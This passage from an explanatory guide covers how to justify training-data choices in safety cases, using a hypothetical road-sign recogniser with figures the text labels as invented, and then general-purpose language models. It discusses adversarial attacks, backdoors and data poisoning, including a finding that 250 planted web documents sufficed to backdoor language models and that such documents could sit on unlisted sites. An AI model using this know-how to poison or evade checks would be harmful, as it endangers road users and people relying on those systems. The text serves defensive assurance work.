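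Paterson and colleagues recommend mathematical proofs that small changes to an input won't change the output, which would rule out some adversarial examples. But they note that the proofs don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. In their example, the developers may start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. They justify this by pointing out that the driving scenes are similar, and don't consider whether the network contains a backdoor.

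### Guidance that covers attacks

The 2022 edition of SCSC's guidance sets separate objectives for changing conditions and attacks. For changing conditions, SCSC asks developers to show that the data captures the behaviour they want, that they have protected against distribution shift, and that the system tolerates inputs unlike its training data. For attacks, it asks them to control how they acquire data and to show that the system tolerates deliberate attempts to disrupt it. Developers may treat an objective superficially if they can justify doing so with evidence.

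SCSC also asks developers to test each variant of an algorithm. This matters if the developer adds foreign signs partly to sell the recogniser abroad. Tests of a French version would be evidence for the British version only to the extent that their operational domains are similar.

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SCSC, 2024) still uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that it can apply to many industries, and users are expected to justify how they have interpreted them. A developer can't do this by simply stating that the training data is suitable.

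NCSC's principles are mainly about attacks. Besides its advice on untrusted data, NCSC recommends recording where a data set can and can't be used, and keeping every version of it so that the developer can return to a sound one after tampering. It also warns that publishing too much about training data and performance can help an attacker. The developer may therefore need a full safety case for reviewers and a shorter one for the public.

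*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, comes closest to asking developers to justify a balance. It recommends that the safety case cover the balance between an algorithm's performance on test data and its ability to generalise. But this is a warning about overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, and both sides of that balance concern ordinary inputs.

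Dstl's definition of the operational domain is more useful here because it includes adversarial inputs, which Ashmore and colleagues allowed to lie outside the domain. Under Dstl's definition, a developer who claims that a recogniser works throughout its operational domain is also claiming that it works on adversarial inputs, and needs evidence for that.

### Legal and sector requirements

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires the systems to be resilient to faults and to attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital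 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars come under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so the two articles would only indirectly affect a road-sign recogniser sold in the EU.

Sector guidance also tends to treat data representativeness and security separately. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for data that is complete and representative of the operational domain, and separately for an assessment of security risks. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to show that their data represents the intended patients, and discusses poisoning and evasion under cybersecurity.

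BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) is the British edition of the international specification ISO/TS 5083. According to BSI, it gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of cars and lorries with higher levels of automation, and outlines cybersecurity considerations. Another specification, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has supported work on it.

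AMLAS, SCSC's 2022 objectives, Dstl's guide and the two articles of the AI Act don't require developers to weigh robustness to changing conditions against vulnerability to attack when choosing training data. Paterson and colleagues say it is an open question how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective. Developers who follow all this guidance will have most of the evidence for such a comparison, but they will have to make the comparison themselves.

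### A worked justification

Suppose the developer of the British recogniser is choosing between British, European and worldwide photographs. All the figures in this example are invented.

#### The operational domain

He defines the domain before he collects or tests anything:

- public roads in Great Britain, at up to 70 miles per hour
- 50 classes of permanent sign, seen through one model of camera
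- day and night, in clear weather, rain, fog and snow
- signs with minor damage, or with up to half their surface hidden
- people who may put tape or stickers on signs but can't reach the car's software

He also states what the car does with the answer. NIST's *Traffic Sign Recognition Use Case Profile* notes that this depends on the level of automation, and that at lower levels the car may only display the sign on the dashboard. The car in this example brakes for stop signs by itself, so a wrong answer is far more dangerous. Dstl adds that the amount of evidence should also depend on how many systems will be in use and for how long. Ten prototypes on trial for a month need less evidence than 100,000 cars on the road for ten years.

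#### The comparison

Each training set has 50,000 photographs, 1,000 for each class. The developer includes a foreign sign only if it means the same as one of the 50 British signs, and gives it that sign's label, so task breadth stays the same. (A French 50 sign is in kilometres per hour, but the recogniser only has to read the number.) He trains five copies of the same network on each set and averages their results.

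The company's own cars took all the test photographs in Britain, and a separate team chose 1,000 for each of four regions of the domain. That team attacks every network with the same strong methods and the same limit on changes to the photographs, and it tailors those changes to each network.

| | British | European | Worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs from company cars | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
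| Photographs from a contracted supplier | 0 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Photographs that the public uploaded | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Photographs with snow, from any source | 300 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Accuracy, clear by day | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Accuracy, rain at night | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Accuracy, fog | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, snow | 75% | 91% | 92% |
| Robust accuracy, clear by day | 62% | 60% | 54% |
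| Robust accuracy, rain at night | 48% | 50% | 46% |
| Robust accuracy, fog | 35% | 43% | 41% |
| Robust accuracy, snow | 11% | 38% | 36% |

Accuracy in clear daylight is the ordinary accuracy, and the next three rows give accuracy under shift.

#### The choice

Before the tests, the developer required each training set to give at least 90 percent accuracy and 30 percent robust accuracy in every region. The British set fails both requirements in snow, while the European and worldwide sets pass. He chooses the European set because the worldwide set gains only one percentage point of accuracy in snow and includes 20,000 photographs that outsiders could have tampered with.

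The British set's only advantage in the test results is its robust accuracy on clear days, which is 62 percent compared with 60 percent for the European set. With 1,000 photographs per region, a difference this small could be due to chance. But the developer can assume it is real and ask how common attacks would have to be for it to matter.

Suppose 90 percent of the signs a car passes appear in clear daylight, 6 percent in rain at night, 3 percent in fog and 1 percent in snow. With British training, the recogniser misreads 1.60 percent of ordinary signs and 40.2 percent of attacked ones. With European training, the figures are 1.32 and 41.3 percent. If all errors are equally harmful, British training is better only if attackers alter more than about 19 percent of all signs.

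This calculation also assumes that attackers don't time their attacks to the weather. An attacker who waits for snow succeeds 89 percent of the time against the recogniser trained on British data and 62 percent against the one trained on European data.

The European set does make the developer more vulnerable to tampering at his supplier. If the supplier or one of its staff planted 250 photographs, they would make up 0.5 percent of the training set. The developer has company staff relabel a sample, stores a digital fingerprint of every file, and uses none of the supplier's photographs for testing. These precautions make tampering harder but don't prove there is no backdoor.

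#### The remaining gaps

The developer should list the weaknesses of the set he has chosen as well as its advantages. NIST's profile describes a risk register, which records each risk with its owner, likelihood, impact and planned response, and which the team updates throughout the project. His register would have at least three entries:

- Most attacks still succeed in snow, and 40 percent succeed on clear days. The recogniser can't be the car's only protection against running a stop sign.
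- The attacks altered pixels in photographs. The team has not yet tested tape and stickers on real signs.
- The European set has 20 times as many photographs of snow as the British one, so the comparison doesn't show whether foreign signs helped at all. A British set with 6,000 photographs from Scottish winters might do just as well without the supplier.

To address the vulnerability to attack, the developer could use an architecture that SCSC describes, in which conventional software provides a slower but safe way of driving and a switch controls when it takes over. For example, the car might slow down whenever a map shows a stop sign that the recogniser has not reported.

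#### Monitoring in use

Paterson and colleagues distinguish online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it runs, and the system switches to another component or mode if the component fails to meet them. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that might make the requirements themselves out of date.

Online monitoring is difficult because the car has no correct answers to check the recogniser against. NCSC warns designers not to rely on a model to detect a rise in its own error rate. The developer therefore needs an independent check, such as comparing the recogniser's answers with the map and the driver's actions. Staff can also label a few hundred road photographs each month, including some from every region of the domain.

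Offline monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody thought of during design. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it sometimes classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue, a hazard that was not identified in the original analysis. Monitoring might similarly reveal that the recogniser reads signs correctly but sometimes applies a slip road's speed limit to the motorway.

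The safety case should also state what would make the developer reconsider his choice of data:

- accuracy below 90 percent in any region in two successive monthly samples
- a new attack that reduces robust accuracy below 30 percent in any region
- evidence that someone tampered with the supplier's photographs
- a new camera, a new or changed sign, or a plan to sell the recogniser abroad
- enough British photographs of snow to repeat the comparison without foreign signs

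The developer should also repeat the final tests, including the attacks, on the hardware in the car. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, the car stores the network's parameters less precisely than the development machines did, which may reduce performance.

### How a reviewer could fault it

Dstl advises developers to look for evidence against their own system, and suggests that those who find none probably haven't looked hard enough. A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to the comparison of training sets, because if the models trained on each set pass every test, the tests may be too easy.

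#### Breadth confused with size

The comparison avoids this fault because all three sets have 50,000 photographs. But to make room for 25,000 European photographs, the developer took out 25,000 British ones, which he wouldn't do in practice. If he puts them back for the final product, he will be selling a recogniser he hasn't tested. A reviewer should check that the results in the safety case come from the final network, and that the equal-sized comparison is presented separately as evidence for the choice of data.

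#### A weak attack

If the team had used only the single-step FGSM attack, all three sets might have reached 30 percent robust accuracy in every region, and the developer would have seen no difference in security between them. A reviewer should ask whether the attackers knew the network's parameters, how long they searched, and whether robust accuracy was still falling with further search when they stopped. If it was, the reported figure is too high.

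Developers should also test attacks that could happen in the operational domain. The domain in this example includes people who might put tape on signs, but the tests changed individual pixels, which a person at the roadside can't do. Tape also stays on the sign in every frame of the video. If the recogniser missed 5 percent of frames independently, it would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 times. Tape that works from every distance could make it miss every frame, so meeting a requirement for the share of frames recognised correctly is little evidence of safety under attack.

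#### Averages that hide regions

When each region is weighted by how common it is, average robust accuracy is 60 percent for the British set and 59 percent for the European one. A developer who reported only these averages could argue that British training is at least as secure, even though robust accuracy in snow is 11 percent for the British set and 38 percent for the European one.

A single figure for a region can also hide differences between types of sign. The 91 percent figure for snow might combine 97 percent for warning signs with 60 percent for stop signs. The reviewer should ask for separate results for the signs that matter most, with enough photographs of each to make the results reliable.

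#### A domain drawn to fit the data

The British set fails only in snow. If the developer removes snow from the operational domain, the set passes without any improvement to the recogniser, because its lowest accuracy is then 93 percent and its lowest robust accuracy is 35 percent.

Excluding snow could still be reasonable if the company sells the car only for use in a warehouse, or if the car can reliably detect snow and return control to the driver in good time. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the car will leave its domain in a British winter, how it will detect this, and what it will do next. The reviewer should also compare the date the domain was defined with the date of the first test results. In AMLAS, engineers describe the operating environment in the first stage and don't specify the data until the third, which makes it easier to notice if a developer changed the domain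 after testing.

A developer can make the opposite mistake by defining the domain so broadly that nobody could test it. "All road conditions" includes floods, forest fires and signs in Welsh, and a reviewer can't tell from the phrase which of these the developer considered.

### General-purpose models

A safety case for the recogniser depends on a defined operational domain and access to the training data. Both are usually missing for general-purpose language models. People use these models for tasks the provider never planned, and the companies that build products on them seldom know in detail what the training data contained. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for components such as image classifiers, not for general-purpose language models.

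#### What the provider can present

Without a list of possible uses, the provider can't calculate what share of them the training data covers. It can instead name the languages, subjects and kinds of task that it supports, and report ordinary performance and resistance to attack for each. The developer of the hypothetical model with 50 languages and 40 subjects could test a sample of the 2,000 combinations, including many that safety training left out, and report how often the model refuses harmful requests. A refusal rate for English alone wouldn't show how the model behaves in other languages, just as the recogniser's robust accuracy on clear days doesn't show how it performs in other weather.

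The provider can also sort real requests by language and subject, and check whether its tests include the common ones. This would show how customers use the model but not how attackers might, so it can't replace deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Providers must give the types and approximate size of the data, name the large public data sets they used, and list the main websites they collected data from. They must also say whether they used private, user or synthetic data, and describe how they dealt with copyright and illegal content.

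This information is more useful for judging source breadth than input breadth. A reader might learn from a summary that a provider collected much of its text from public websites, but not how many documents discuss British road signs, how many of those are out of date, or how the model performs on them. The summary also contains no results from attacks.

Even the summary's list of sources is incomplete. Most providers have to list only the largest 10 percent of the domain names they collected from, measured by the amount of content. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their models, and an attacker could put that many on sites the summary doesn't list.

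A complete public list of the websites used for training would give attackers a better idea of where to plant documents, which is the danger NCSC warns about. The provider could instead give an independent reviewer confidential access to the list, the filters and the attack tests, and publish the reviewer's findings. The public would have to trust the reviewer, but would learn more than it would from the list alone.

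#### What the deployer can present

A company that uses a general-purpose model for one purpose can still define its own operational domain. The driving school's chatbot, for example, has to answer learners' questions about British road signs and refuse other requests. The school can't analyse the pretraining data, so it shouldn't claim the data covers British signs adequately, but it can test the finished chatbot on every sign in the Highway Code. The test questions should be worded the way learners write, including some with spelling mistakes and some in other languages.

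The school can present the same evidence as the recogniser's developer for the parts that the school controls. It can document its fine-tuning data in full, compare at least two versions of that data at equal size, and report each version's correct answers, refusals of off-topic requests and rate of successful attacks. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, the school should also test how the model responds to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

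The chatbot may also behave differently if the provider replaces the model with one trained on different data, even if the school changes nothing. The school's contract should therefore require notice of any change to the model, and its safety case should name the exact version the school tested.
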